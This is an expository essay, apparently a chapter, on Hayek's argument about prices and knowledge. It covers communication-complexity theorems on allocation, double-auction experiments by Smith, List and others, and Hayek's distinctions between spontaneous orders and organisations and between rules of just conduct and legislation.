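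The general proof extends this idea. When the questions end, each participant's answers are consistent with a range of valuations. Since nobody can see anyone else's valuation, any combination drawn from these ranges might be the true one, so the chosen allocation must be the best under every such combination. The extra price each participant would pay for an alternative allocation is then set equal to the most he could gain from it, given his answers. At those prices he never wants to switch. Neither does the seller, whose extra revenue would be the sum of these largest possible gains. That sum cannot be above zero, because then some possible combination of valuations would make the alternative better than the chosen allocation.

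Nisan and Segal prove that a procedure that is efficient for all possible valuations must be able to reveal a price for every bundle of items. Two licences can form three bundles, and *L* items can form 2^*L* − 1, so thirty items require 1,073,741,823 prices. The proof pairs any first bidder with a second who values each bundle at exactly what the first would lose by giving it up. Every way of dividing the items between them then has the same total value, so the supporting prices have to match the first bidder's values exactly. A procedure that can deal with every such pair therefore has to convey as much information as a complete account of one person's preferences.

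The theorem supports Hayek insofar as it shows that prices are unavoidable. A planner who found the best allocation without mentioning prices would have collected enough information to write them down. But Lange had already accepted that planners need prices, so the theorem does not favour a market over his planning board. It also limits Hayek's claim that prices economise on information. In his example of the tin market, one price was enough for everybody, but in the theorem's setting the price list can be as long as the preferences it was supposed to summarise.

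Accepting a good allocation instead of the best one does not, in general, greatly reduce the communication required. With two bidders, a seller who auctions all the items as one lot always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. To guarantee more than half with 40 items, the bidders would have to send about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal put at 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of typing. Computers can exchange that much easily, but 60 items would require about 15 million gigabytes. These figures are for the worst case. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions for which the average amount of communication grows exponentially with the number of items, though they did not claim that those distributions were realistic.

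Even when every bidder knows his own values and reports them truthfully, there is too much information to send. Nisan and Segal thought communication was a tighter bottleneck in practice than computation, because programs could already find the best allocation of hundreds of items once the bids were in.

A procedure can also end by revealing prices without having quoted them along the way. Segal describes a problem he constructed with Nisan in which bidders can find the efficient allocation by communicating a number of bits proportional to the number of items, but an organiser who may only quote prices and ask people what they would buy needs exponentially many questions. So the theorem does not establish that a market is the best way to find an efficient allocation.

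### Where a little communication goes a long way

One price per item is enough if the items are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes a buyer want less of another. Nisan and Segal give a procedure that finds these prices, 30 for 30 items, with a manageable amount of communication. Under the weaker condition that each extra item adds less value the more a buyer already has, exact efficiency for 30 items can still require communicating more than 155 million numbers. But under this condition, handing out the items one at a time, each to the person who announces the highest extra value for it, always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. With ten bidders and 30 items, this takes 300 numbers.

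Identical items are easy in a different way, because a nearly optimal division needs little communication. Dividing a million identical units between two users with no loss may require a procedure to convey a million numbers. But if each user reports only the quantities at which his value passes each hundredth of the most the whole stock could be worth to anyone, the reports take about 2,000 bits per user, and the resulting division falls short of the best by at most two hundredths of that maximum. Tin, Hayek's favourite example, is this kind of good, so it is one of the easiest cases.

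Prices are also less necessary if people can accept a small risk of missing the best allocation. In an example adapted from Segal, two partners must choose one of a million projects, and each project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suiting each partner, independently. About a hundred projects will suit each partner, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none suits both. If one partner picks a project he likes, the choice is almost certainly as good as any available, and naming it takes only 20 bits. Proving that nothing better exists would take well over a hundred bits. Segal connects this with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of firms, in which a manager's authority replaces prices because discovering the right prices costs too much.

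### One report or several rounds

Hurwicz noticed that a planner who collects full reports finishes after two exchanges, while exchanges in a market may continue for a long time. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013), in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, worked out how much the extra exchanges help. In their model of central planning, everyone sends one message at the same time and the planner then decides. In the alternative, people exchange messages over several rounds.

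Their simpler case has *n* people and *n* items. Each person wants one item from a private list, and the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible. Someone allowed to send only a short message doesn't know which part of his list matters. A thousand people may all name the same popular item and leave out unpopular ones they would have liked just as much.

They can find this out over several rounds. All prices start at zero. In each round, everyone without an item names one at random from those that are best for him at current prices. The price of each named item goes up a little, and the item goes to one of the people who named it. The number of rounds needed to get close to the best result grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and nobody sends more than the name of one item per round. With a million people and a million items, a name takes 20 bits. In that case, ignoring constant factors,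 one round guarantees only a thousandth of the best result, two rounds a hundredth and five rounds a tenth.

The exponential savings need not be decisive in this case, because a person's complete yes-or-no list for a million items would fill only 125 kilobytes, and a modern planner could collect all the lists. The savings matter more in the paper's harder case, where people value bundles and two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. A full description of such preferences is exponentially long. With a manageable amount of communication, several rounds of exchange can always secure half of the greatest possible value, but one round cannot guarantee any fixed share, because the shortfall grows with the number of items.

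This counts against a planner who sends out one questionnaire and then issues the plan, but not against Lange's board, which keeps revising its prices. Dobzinski and colleagues set Lange's scheme aside in a footnote because it can essentially simulate a market and so has the same informational abilities.

If people's valuations are independent draws from distributions that everybody knows, even a one-shot planner can achieve half of the greatest possible value on average by taking single bids on each item. People need to tell a planner less when he can infer more about them in advance.

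Assadi (2017), in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, found that allocating *m* items reasonably well with reasonably short messages requires a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as log *m* divided by log log *m*. Dobzinski and colleagues had already found a method that needs about log *m* rounds, so little uncertainty remains about the number required. For a million items, ignoring constants, it is somewhere between five and twenty. A board could consult firms that often in a day, and for this purpose it would need no more rounds than a market.

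The other half of Hayek's claim, that people need to learn very little to act correctly, also has a mathematical version. *Coordination Complexity* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2018) studies a coordinator who knows everything and wants to guide a population with one short broadcast. Suppose a million people each want one item, each would accept only some of the 100 types available, and supplies are limited. Telling each person what to take would require about 6.6 million bits. The broadcast needs roughly 2,000, because its length depends mainly on the number of types and hardly at all on the number of people.

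The broadcast consists of slightly adjusted prices. At ordinary market-clearing prices, many people are indifferent between several goods, and if they all choose the same one, it runs out. The coordinator therefore calculates prices for a slightly altered problem in which everybody has exactly one best choice. Cummings and colleagues assume that the coordinator already has all the facts and that people follow the instructions, so their result supports Hayek on how little people need to hear but does not show whether a planner could ever learn enough to write the broadcast. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, similarly distinguish where information is held from where it is processed. In human groups the information is almost always scattered, but the processing can be central, as when an election commission counts votes, or spread among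 the participants, as in a market.

### Markets in the laboratory

None of these theorems shows that real people find the right prices. In the 1940s Edward Chamberlin had his students walk around and bargain in private, and in 39 of 46 classroom markets they made more trades than the competitive model predicts. Some of these trades must have involved people who would not have traded at the competitive price.

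Smith (1962) used a different market, a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and anyone may accept at any time. He divided his subjects at random into buyers and sellers, and gave each buyer a private card showing the highest price he could pay for one unit. Because the experimenter knows all the cards, he can calculate the competitive price in advance. The usual measure of success is efficiency, the share of the greatest possible gains from trade that the traders achieve.

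In 1982 Smith gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the claim that such traders will capture the gains even though each knows only his own card, nobody takes prices as given and nobody is in charge. His paper, reprinted as *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1991), compared this with two rival explanations of why competition works. One is that there are too many traders for any of them to affect the price, and the other is that traders know everything about supply and demand. Smith reviewed the laboratory evidence and found strong support for the Hayek hypothesis.

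One of the markets in the 1982 paper had only four buyers and four sellers, trading by computer. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) lists it among earlier experiments with the same lopsided design. All buyers have the same value and all sellers have the same cost, $1.10 lower. If the sellers have five more units than the buyers want, competition should push the price down until the buyers get the whole $1.10. Smith's market had five periods of excess supply, then five of excess demand, when the sellers should get the whole $1.10.

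Smith and Arlington Williams published results from six sessions with this design in 1990. In all six, prices reached the competitive level by the fifth period, and in 28 of the first 30 periods traders made all 11 of the efficient trades. The trades are weaker evidence than the price movement, because any 11 trades at any price would have produced the full gain. Prices moved against the interests of half the traders, none of whom knew how lopsided the market was.

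In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that a market can be highly efficient even when its traders do very little thinking. They replaced human traders in a double auction with computer programs that made random bids and offers between 1 and 200 and had no memory, strategy or ability to learn. When the programs could make losses, efficiency averaged a little under 80 per cent across five markets and was below 50 per cent in one of them. When the market's rules stopped them from trading at a loss, average efficiency rose to about 99 per cent, roughly the same as with human traders in the same markets.

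Gode and Sunder's result supports Hayek's view that the participants need to understand very little, but it weakens efficiency figures as evidence of enterprise or discovery, since their programs had neither. In Smith's lopsided design, people push prices to the competitive level, but random traders would do much worse. Their bids would lie anywhere below the buyers' value and their offers anywhere above the sellers' cost, so trades would take place in the middle of that range and nothing would move prices towards the competitive level.

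The kind of market matters. In *Competitive Market Institutions* (1982), Smith, Williams and colleagues reported 48 experiments comparing double auctions with sealed bids. The conditions they list for the markets they had in mind include private values, at least four traders on each side, and supply and demand that stay the same for at least two or three periods. That stability makes the test easier than real life as Hayek described it, where conditions change every day. Double auctions do recover when the experimenter changes supply and demand during a session, but the new conditions then last long enough for traders to learn them.

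Giving traders more information does not necessarily help a market. In four early experiments, Smith told all traders everyone's values and costs, and prices no longer converged reliably. He remarked in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) that one would expect the opposite. He suggested that sellers who could see how little they were about to earn held out for more, and that buyers may have given in out of fairness or fear of missing a trade. Kimbrough and Smyth repeated the test with four buyers and four sellers and found that prices did converge under complete information. The market failed when individual traders held enough units to raise the price by keeping some back, whether or not they knew everyone's values and costs. This exception is important because many real industries have a few firms large enough to do this.

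### Markets outside the laboratory

Smith asked in 1982 whether his results would hold in the field. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, reviews the experiments that have since tried to answer this question. The main ones are by the economist John List, who recruited people at sports memorabilia conventions. Twelve dealers acted as sellers at their own tables, and twelve visitors walked around as buyers. The items for sale were identical, and each person knew only his own value or cost. Full efficiency required seven trades at a price between $13 and $14. The participants bargained face to face, as Chamberlin's students had, for five rounds. On average they achieved 90 per cent of the possible gains from trade, and 95 per cent in the last three rounds. With only four sellers, each with three units, efficiency was between 94 and 98 per cent in every round.

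Children under 13 reached only 69 per cent efficiency on average, though those who often traded cards in real life reached 89. People from African villages with little experience of markets achieved smaller gains, and their prices did not converge even in a double auction. When List and a colleague let the four sellers meet in private, some groups raised their own earnings but reduced the total. In another set of markets, efficiency was lowest, at 82 per cent, when both buyers and sellers were experienced, but List ran only one session of each kind, so this may be chance. An older classroom experiment in Prague suggests that experience of markets may matter less. *Efficiency in Markets* reports that 121 students from 26 countries, mostly in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, reached the efficient outcomes in Smith's double auction.

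Small groups of people with private information usually trade well if the rules are good, nobody dominates the market and they have had some practice. These experiments hardly test whether such groups do better than they would under a planner's direction. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues admit that using no trade at all as the benchmark is something of a straw man, and that Hayek wanted to compare markets with government direction. They suggest an experiment in which a committee sets the prices and the researchers vary what it knows and what it stands to gain. That would test the dispute between Hayek and Lange much more directly.

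### New goods, unsettled preferences and lies

In the theorems, the list of goods is complete before anyone sends a message. Nisan and Segal can count the bundles because they know there are *L* items. A new alloy or a cheaper way to make solder is not on the list, and nobody can send a message about its price until somebody has thought of it. The experiments have the same limit because List's dealers could not invent a better card to sell. The premise that competition creates new knowledge is therefore almost untested. It might be Hayek's best argument against planners, but no theorem or experiment described here supports it.

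The theorems and experiments also treat preferences as fixed in advance. Laboratory subjects read theirs off a card, and the people in the theorems know what they would pay for every bundle. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that Hayek disagreed, because he thought people learn how much they value things partly through competition. If Hayek was right, a buyer asked for a billion valuations could not give most of them, even if he had time to send them all. Market efficiency would also be harder to define, because the standard for judging the outcome would depend on the process that produced it.

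Most of the theorems also assume that people tell the truth, as Hayek did for the sake of argument when he answered Lange. Sometimes this assumption can be dropped with little extra communication. Nisan and Segal describe a remedy that works with any procedure for finding the allocation with the greatest total value. Afterwards, everybody reports what the outcome is worth to him, and the organiser pays each person the sum of what all the others reported. The outcome's value to each person plus his payment then equals the total value for the whole group, so he cannot gain by misleading anyone. The payments are enormous, but the organiser can recover money by charging entry fees that do not depend on a person's own answers.

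In other cases, getting honest advice takes much longer. Segal describes an example he worked out with Ronald Fadel, in which a manager has a goal and an expert knows how to achieve various goals but has his own preferences. The quick method is for the manager to state the goal and the expert to explain how to reach it. But an expert who knows the goal can slant his advice toward the result he prefers. He will be honest if he doesn't know what the manager wants, but then he has to explain how to achieve every goal the manager might have. Fadel and Segal showed that any procedure that keeps this expert honest takes almost as long as having him share everything he knows.

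## Spontaneous orders and organisations

In the second chapter of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek grouped the market with crystals, languages and morals as spontaneous orders, and contrasted them with armies and firms, which people deliberately arrange. Much of his later politics depends on this contrast, because he used it to separate what a government can arrange from what it can only influence through general rules.

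### Cosmos and taxis

Hayek used two Greek words to distinguish kinds of order. A *taxis*, which he called an organisation in English, is an order that someone makes by putting the parts in their places or directing their movements, as a general draws up an army for battle. A *cosmos*, or spontaneous order, grows as the parts respond to their own surroundings.

A made order can be only as complicated as its maker can survey, while a grown order may depend on more facts than any brain could take in. Made orders are also usually visible, like a regiment on parade. The world market in tin is not visible, because it consists of relations among buyers and sellers that an observer has to work out with the help of a theory. Hayek called such an order abstract, and it can last while all its members come and go. A made order serves, or once served, its maker's purpose, whereas a grown order has no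 purpose of its own, though people may rely on it for thousands of different purposes.

Hayek treated only the difference in purpose between spontaneous orders and organisations as strict. He allowed that a spontaneous order might be simple or easy to see, like the path walkers wear across a field.

### What rules fix and what they leave open

Hayek wrote that a chemist cannot make a crystal by placing the atoms one at a time, but can create the conditions in which they arrange themselves. He found a school experiment with iron filings even more instructive. A teacher scatters filings on a sheet of paper over a magnet, and they link up into curved chains. Anyone who knows the laws of magnetism, the rules the filings follow, can predict the general shape of the chains, but not which of the infinitely many possible curves they will take. That also depends on where each filing lands, how heavy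 and rough it is, and how uneven the paper is.

In Hayek's view, the same applies to people. Someone who relies on such forces can bring about an order far more complex than he could arrange himself, because each person adapts to facts the organiser doesn't know. For the same reason, he has less control over the particulars. A government that protects property and enforces contracts can expect bakeries to open in a growing town, but it cannot know on which streets. If it insists on a bakery in a particular street, it has to direct a baker to open there, and it loses the use of whatever the baker knew about a better site.

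Unlike iron filings near a magnet, people can break rules. Hayek thought that people follow some rules because their situations are alike, as when most of them prefer a higher income to a lower one, and other rules because they grew up with them. But each person would gain by ignoring certain rules as long as everyone else kept them, so a society may have to enforce these.

Not every rule produces an order. Hayek imagined a society where each person tries to kill anyone he meets, or runs away on sight. Everybody would behave with perfect regularity, but cooperation would be impossible. People could predict each other's behaviour quite well but could not make plans that fit together, so correct expectations alone are too loose a definition of order.

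### Organisations inside a wider order

Hayek thought that cosmos (spontaneous order) and taxis (organisation) exist together in the same society. Families, farms, firms and government departments are organisations, and in a free society a spontaneous order coordinates them. The same group can also be both at different times, as when a tribe follows custom in its daily routine but takes orders from a chief when it hunts or fights.

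Government is an organisation, and Hayek compared its unusual job to that of a factory's maintenance squad, which keeps the machinery running but does not decide what the factory makes. He also expected government to provide some services that the market supplies badly, and in that role he considered it one organisation among many.

Large organisations also need rules, because whoever runs them wants the members to use knowledge he does not have. But these rules fill the gaps that commands leave. They differ from post to post, and a member needs to know the purpose of his task to apply them. The rules of a spontaneous order, by contrast, apply to people who share no purpose.

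Hayek therefore argues that modern society could become so complex only because nobody was planning it, and he rejects the claim that its complexity now makes planning necessary. A society organised entirely by one mind would, in his view, be extremely primitive, because it could contain only the facts that mind had absorbed. This assumes that whoever directs a society must know all its facts. Large firms already avoid that limit by delegating, so the argument shows that complete central direction would be crude, but not how far an organisation that delegates well could grow.

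### An order and the origin of its rules

Hayek's readers often assume that a spontaneous order must rest on rules that grew spontaneously. He denied it. The order of people's actions can be spontaneous, he wrote, even if it rests on rules that are "entirely the result of deliberate design". His reason was that how things turn out still depends on circumstances that the author of the rules did not know and could not have known. The origin of the rules and the character of the order are therefore separate matters, and any combination is possible:

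| | Rules that grew | Rules that someone wrote |
|---|---|---|
| **Spontaneous order** | A village market that runs on custom | A stock exchange with a printed rulebook |
| **Organisation** | A hunting party under a chief whose authority rests on tradition | An army with written regulations |

Like the stock exchange, the laboratory markets that the economist Vernon Smith ran were spontaneous orders. Smith wrote every rule of the auction, but the traders determined the prices.

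This distinction settles some disputes. The American judge Richard Posner saw a tension between Hayek's belief in spontaneous order and his admiration for the United States Constitution, which a group of experts drafted. The economist Donald Boudreaux answered that the drafters had built on English common law. Both were discussing where the rules came from, but Americans who trade, move house and found companies under the Constitution would form a spontaneous order whether Posner or Boudreaux was right.

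Hayek's emphasis shifted over time. According to Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009), he wrote early on about planning general systems of rules. Barry (1982), in *Hayek's Theory of Spontaneous Order II*, observes that *The Constitution of Liberty* still allowed a market order to develop under general codes of law, while the later trilogy focuses almost exclusively on the virtues of law that judges discover case by case. Many commentators see a contradiction between Hayek's praise of undesigned institutions and his own draft of a constitution, but Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, argues from the texts that the two are compatible. Servant seems right on the logic, since Hayek could design a framework and leave everything inside it to grow.

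### The argument against interference

Hayek's case against "interference" extends his objection to the official who overrides a builder. The official works from different knowledge and for a different end, so his command disturbs a mutual adjustment of plans that he cannot see. In the second volume of the trilogy Hayek compared society to a clock, which we interfere with by pushing the hands round but not by oiling the works.

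Hayek's idea of interference is narrower than many of his admirers suppose. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he explained that Adam Smith and his successors objected to a method of government action, whatever its aim. They would not have called a new law interference if it applied equally to everyone for an indefinite time. The test for any measure is therefore whether officials can carry it out by enforcing a general rule.

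A price cap fails the test even though it binds every seller. It creates a shortage, as in the tin market, and Hayek held that the decision about who goes without can only be discretionary. Control of prices thus becomes control of quantities. "Only" is too strong, because officials could follow a rule of equal shares. But equal shares ignore who needs the goods most, which is why they cost the three firms nearly twice as much as allocating the tin by price. The cap fails because it either requires knowledge that officials lack or wastes the knowledge that buyers have.

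A tax does better than a command. Suppose the mines are all working again and will not sell tin for less than 3 a kilogram, and the government adds a tax of 2. Tin is worth 4 to the can maker, so he switches to his substitute rather than pay 5. This loses 1 on every kilogram he would have bought, but no official had to pick him out, and the other two firms go on as before. Hayek accepted taxes that pay for services the market would not supply, such as most roads and sanitation, and thought the only question was whether the benefits were worth the cost. A tax on one named firm would be different, since it amounts to a command backed by a charge.

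A pollution limit can be a general rule or a separate command to each factory. A rule that no factory may discharge more than 5 tonnes of waste is general, and Hayek would have judged it by comparing costs and gains, as he did bans on phosphorus matches and night work. Such a rule can pass his test and still be wasteful. Suppose two factories each discharge 10 tonnes, and one can clean up a tonne for 2 and the other for 8. The limit costs them 10 and 40, or 50 in total. With a charge of 5 a tonne, the first would clean up all its waste and the second would pay the charge, so the same total reduction would cost 20. An official could get that result by setting a separate limit for each factory, but only if he knew their costs, and he would then be issuing the individual commands that Hayek opposed. Hayek did say that conformity with general rules was necessary but not sufficient for good policy.

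One of Hayek's own examples strains the argument further. He approved of officials destroying a farmer's cattle to stop a contagious disease, which is a very specific command. He defended it because a court can check whether the order follows from a general rule. But the rule does not change the fact that the farmer knows his herd better than the inspector does. The order is justified because the inspector knows about the disease, and because most of the losses would fall on others if it spread. Hayek's argument from mutual adjustment therefore supports a strong presumption against isolated commands, but that presumption weakens wherever people's separate decisions ignore harm to their neighbours.

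### Hard cases

Timothy Sandefur, an American lawyer, denies that there is a principled difference between spontaneous and designed orders. In *Four Problems with Spontaneous Order* (Cato Unbound, 2009), he gives the example of a company's new policy on paperwork. Viewed up close, the policy is a plan that an executive imposed, but viewed from a distance, it is one of thousands of experiments in a spontaneous economy. He also tells of an architect who waits a year to see where students walk before paving the campus paths. When the architect returns to pave them, a follower of Hayek tells him to wait another year, because the students have changed. Sandefur concludes that if every plan is part of some larger unplanned process, nobody can object to a plan merely because it is a plan.

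Replying to Timothy Sandefur in *Four Solutions to Sandefur's Problems* (Cato Unbound, 2009), John Hasnas proposes distinguishing organisations from spontaneous orders by whether they have a designated final decision-maker, which only organisations do. Gus diZerega similarly objects in *Timothy Sandefur, F. A. Hayek and Spontaneous Order* (Studies in Emergent Order, 2010) that Sandefur overlooks the difference between a spontaneous order and an organisation that serves as an instrument.

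Hasnas's test works if one first specifies the pattern. The executive had the final say over paperwork in his company, but nobody had it over paperwork across the economy. These are different patterns, and the answer for each stays the same however broadly the observer looks. Sandefur is right, however, that calling an order spontaneous settles little about what to do. Hayek's usable objection is to commands that override local knowledge, not to deliberate plans in general.

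English seems a clear case of spontaneous order, since nobody designed it and its speakers follow rules of grammar that most of them could not state. Esperanto is a harder case, because one man designed its basic grammar and vocabulary, which he published in 1887. But he could not control what speakers have since said and coined, so the language in use is a spontaneous order based on designed rules.

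A large firm is an organisation by Hasnas's test, since its directors can close a division or move anyone to another post, but much of what happens in it is unplanned. Hayek conceded that in the most complex organisations those at the top decide little more than functions and general aims. A firm whose divisions buy from one another at prices they negotiate is close to a market, and remains an organisation mainly because its directors can end the arrangement.

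The planners of a city draw its streets, but they don't decide which shops will do well or which cafés people will meet in. Brasília, which planners laid out as Brazil's capital in the 1950s, also acquired settlements on its outskirts that were never in the plan. In Hayek's terms, the street layout is a taxis, or made order, and the life of the city is mostly a cosmos, or spontaneous order. A zoning map is harder to classify because it applies to any owner, like a general rule, but specifies what must go on in particular places.

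Wikipedia has features of both an organisation and a spontaneous order. Like the members of an organisation, its volunteers share a purpose, which is to write an encyclopaedia, and administrators can lock pages and block users. Yet nobody assigns the articles, and no one person knows everything the encyclopaedia contains. Hayek's two terms do not neatly cover a group that has a common purpose but no assigned tasks. Wikipedia is probably best described as an organisation that leaves its members' work to spontaneous coordination.

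Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economics, was content to say that he knows a spontaneous order when he sees one, and gave the example that Paris gets fed though no one plans it. Relying on recognition in this way makes it easy to notice only the attractive cases. A reply to him, Cato Unbound's *Is "Know It When I See It" Enough?* (2009), includes Soviet black markets among spontaneous orders, along with the *nomenklatura*, the system by which the Communist Party filled important posts.

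### A pattern few would choose

The American economist Thomas Schelling showed how far a spontaneous pattern can depart from what the people in it want. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a household that wants at least half of its neighbours, on the eight surrounding squares, to be of its own kind. Discontented households move to the nearest empty square that meets this demand until everyone is content.

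At the start 43 households were discontented, and on average about half of a household's neighbours were of its own kind. Each move changes both the neighbourhood a household leaves and the one it joins, and Zhang (2004) describes how these side effects lead others to move. When everyone had settled, about four-fifths of the average household's neighbours were of its own kind. The share of households with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from about 10 per cent to 40 per cent. In another run from the same start, where Schelling moved the discontented households in a different order, the share reached two-thirds. A chessboard pattern would also have satisfied everyone, but the moves did not lead to it.

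The degree of segregation depends on how many similar neighbours people want, and it was slight when they wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them. Segregation can arise even if no household dislikes anybody. In one version each household wanted three neighbours of its own kind and did not care who else lived nearby, and the board ended up about as divided as before. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern they form, and he doubted that an "unseen hand" was carrying out some collective wish.

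Hayek could soundly reply that he never claimed every rule gives a good order, and that a preference about neighbours is not one of the rules of conduct he defended. He could add that real segregation had other causes. Schelling left organised discrimination and income differences out of his model, and said that his own subject might come third after these on grounds of civil rights and social equity. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short online note, goes further and claims that the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

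These replies mean that Hayek need not approve of the result, but also that nobody can defend the market merely by pointing out that it has no designer. A defender of markets has to point to something that corrects mistakes, such as prices and losses, which Schelling's board lacks.

Hayek's most useful reply concerns the remedy. An official who tried to create mixed neighbourhoods by command would have to assign houses, and to do it well he would need to know how each household feels about its neighbours. Changing a rule requires less knowledge. In a version of his model where households stand in a line and one kind is a small minority, Schelling found that limiting how far anyone may move leads the minority to form smaller, more frequent clusters. Everyone still gets the neighbours they want while travelling less.

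Schelling noted that when two groups are completely separate and nobody will accept being in too small a minority, integration requires someone to move first, and nobody will. People could solve this by moving together. Hayek's account allows for such cooperation, because he counted the freedom to form organisations for a common aim as part of individual freedom. A housing association that recruits thirty families to move in the same month is a small taxis, or deliberately made order, within the larger spontaneous order.

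## Rules of just conduct and deliberate legislation

After Schelling, a defender of spontaneous order has to say which rules produce a good one. Hayek's answer was the kind of rule he thought judges had arrived at by settling private disputes over many centuries, and which a ruler used to giving orders would never have invented. He called these rules of just conduct, or *nomos*, a Greek word for law. An authority lays down rules of organisation, or *thesis*, to get particular things done.

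### A broken contract and a rationing order

Suppose a merchant has promised to sell the can maker 100 kg of tin in June at 3 a kilogram. In May a mine fails, the price rises to 5, and the merchant refuses to deliver. When the can maker sues, the judge asks what people in the tin trade expect when they agree a fixed price, and concludes that the seller takes the risk of a rise. She does not consider how badly the country needs cans or whether the merchant can afford the loss. The merchant has to pay 200, the extra cost of buying the same amount of tin at the new price. Since tin is worth only 4 a kilogram to the can maker, he keeps the money and uses his substitute. The tin goes to firms that value it more, and the judge did not need to know that those firms existed.

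A ministry could deal with the shortage by ordering that the solder maker and the bearing maker get 100 kg of tin each in June and the can maker none. The tin would end up in the same places. But officials would first have to find out who the users were and what tin was worth to them. Their order would lapse at the end of June, and a new firm that wanted tin would have to apply to them.

| | Rules of just conduct (*nomos*) | Rules of organisation (*thesis*) |
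|---|---|---|
| Whom they bind | Anyone in a situation described in general terms | Members of an organisation, according to their posts |
| What they contain | Mostly things people may not do | Tasks, powers and budgets |
| What they are for | Nothing in particular; people pursue their own aims within them | The aims of whoever directs the organisation |
| What compliance means | Staying within limits, indefinitely | Carrying out an instruction, which is then finished |
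| Where they usually come from | Customs that judges put into words | A ruler or an assembly |

Hayek counted most of what parliaments pass among the rules of organisation. The budget is a plan of action for the government, and the laws on court procedure organise the courts. Even a constitution is, in his view, a superstructure people build to maintain a law they already have. He cited an estimate from 1901 that nine-tenths of each year's British statutes were administrative law. He objected to the rationing order because it directs private firms as if they were departments of the ministry.

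### Why the rules take this form

Hayek argued that law that develops through lawsuits has certain attributes "of necessity". The parties have already acted for their own reasons, usually without any authority knowing what they were doing or having told them to do it. So the judge can only ask whether each did what the other was entitled to expect, not whether they followed instructions, and her answer must also apply to strangers in later disputes. A separate defence of these attributes is that they let people act on knowledge the rule-maker lacks. This defence would also apply to a rule made by a parliament.

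Hayek called the rules abstract because they leave out most facts about the people they apply to. A rule about broken promises, for example, covers a promise, a price and a failure to deliver, and nothing else about the parties. This lets strangers know their legal position without knowing much about each other. Contrary to the usual view among Continental lawyers, he thought that precedent makes law more abstract than a written code does, because a judge who works from earlier cases has to decide which of their facts mattered.

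The rules must also cover an unknown number of future cases. Lawmakers who cannot foresee who will gain from a rule find it hard to favour particular people. Because the rule will also govern later cases, a judge applies it even when the result in the case before her looks bad. If she released poor merchants from their promises, buyers would have to inquire into every merchant's finances, and poor merchants would lose customers. Hayek took this point from Hume, who held that the benefit of such rules comes from the whole system and not from each application.

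Hayek described rules of just conduct as independent of purpose, but he excluded only the pursuit of particular results for particular people. Like language, law helps people with countless purposes that no lawmaker knows, and he accepted that a lawmaker may aim to preserve the order that makes those purposes achievable. The distinction between preserving the order and seeking particular results is less sharp than his phrase suggests, since a lawmaker who wants the order to have some general feature, such as cheap credit, also knows roughly who will benefit.

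Most of the rules are prohibitions because a prohibition rules out a few actions and leaves a person to choose among the rest using what he knows, whereas a command specifies one action and relies only on the commander's knowledge. Some rules do impose positive duties, such as a seller's duty to deliver, though the seller takes that duty on voluntarily. In *Freedom and Coercion*, a reply to a critic first published in 1961, Hayek (1981) also wanted the law to oblige the owner of an oasis's only spring, or the only doctor who can perform an urgent operation, to help people in danger. They could charge the normal price, but only to those able to pay.

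Finally, the rules deal only with actions towards others. No one has grounds to sue over what someone does alone at home, or with willing partners without affecting anyone else, so judges never have occasion to make a rule about it.

Hayek did not count every general rule as a rule of just conduct. He excluded the requirement to drive on the left, although it is public and the same for everyone, and writers on law often give it as an example of a general rule. Nobody has a space of his own to protect on a public road, so the authority that runs the road chooses whatever rule is convenient.

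### Protected domains

A central idea in Hayek's account is what he called the protected domain, the range of things and actions over which a person may decide without interference. Rules cannot guarantee that anyone's plans will succeed, but they can guarantee people the use of certain means. They lay down how a thing becomes someone's, for instance by purchase or inheritance, rather than assigning particular things to particular people. The facts of each case then determine whose it is. Hayek used "property" in John Locke's wide sense, which covers life and liberty as well as possessions, and called it the only way yet found to combine freedom with the absence of conflict.

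The boundaries are easy to draw around a coat or a cart, because what the owner does with it mostly affects only him, but they are harder to draw around land. Suppose smoke from the solder maker's works dirties the sheets at a laundry next door. Each owner is using his own land, so telling them both to stay within their domains does not settle the dispute. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the harm runs both ways, since stopping the smoke harms the works just as allowing it harms the laundry. A judge might ask how much smoke people in such a street normally put up with. That may well be the best she can do, but she is then creating a boundary rather than finding one that already exists.

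Hayek wrote that the concept of property "certainly did not fall ready made from heaven", and that for some things, such as radio waves, spatial boundaries will not work and people may need quite new ideas about control. He claimed that new boundaries should serve the same general aim as the old ones. That rules out some answers, such as setting a boundary by asking whether the government has more use for solder or for clean sheets, but it can leave several others.

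### General rules that oppress

A rule can have most of these attributes and still be terrible. Hamowy (1981), in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a review first published in 1961, made this objection to *The Constitution of Liberty*. Hayek had written there that people who obey general rules, laid down without regard to how they apply to anyone in particular, are not subject to another person's will and are therefore free. Hamowy replied that a law enslaving every male citizen for two years between the ages of 18 and 36 would pass this test. Conscription is such a law, he added, and Hayek had accepted it.

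Hayek conceded that general form alone does not stop a majority from imposing "highly oppressive rules" on dissenters, especially in matters of religious observance. He defended conscription as a coercion that may prevent worse coercion by an invader, and thought the Swiss owed their long period of freedom to accepting it. But he would not replace the requirement of generality with a case-by-case judgment of whether force was necessary to prevent something worse. Somebody would have to make that judgment each time, and he most wanted to avoid government by somebody's opinion. He therefore wanted rules both to be general and to serve the purpose of preventing worse coercion.

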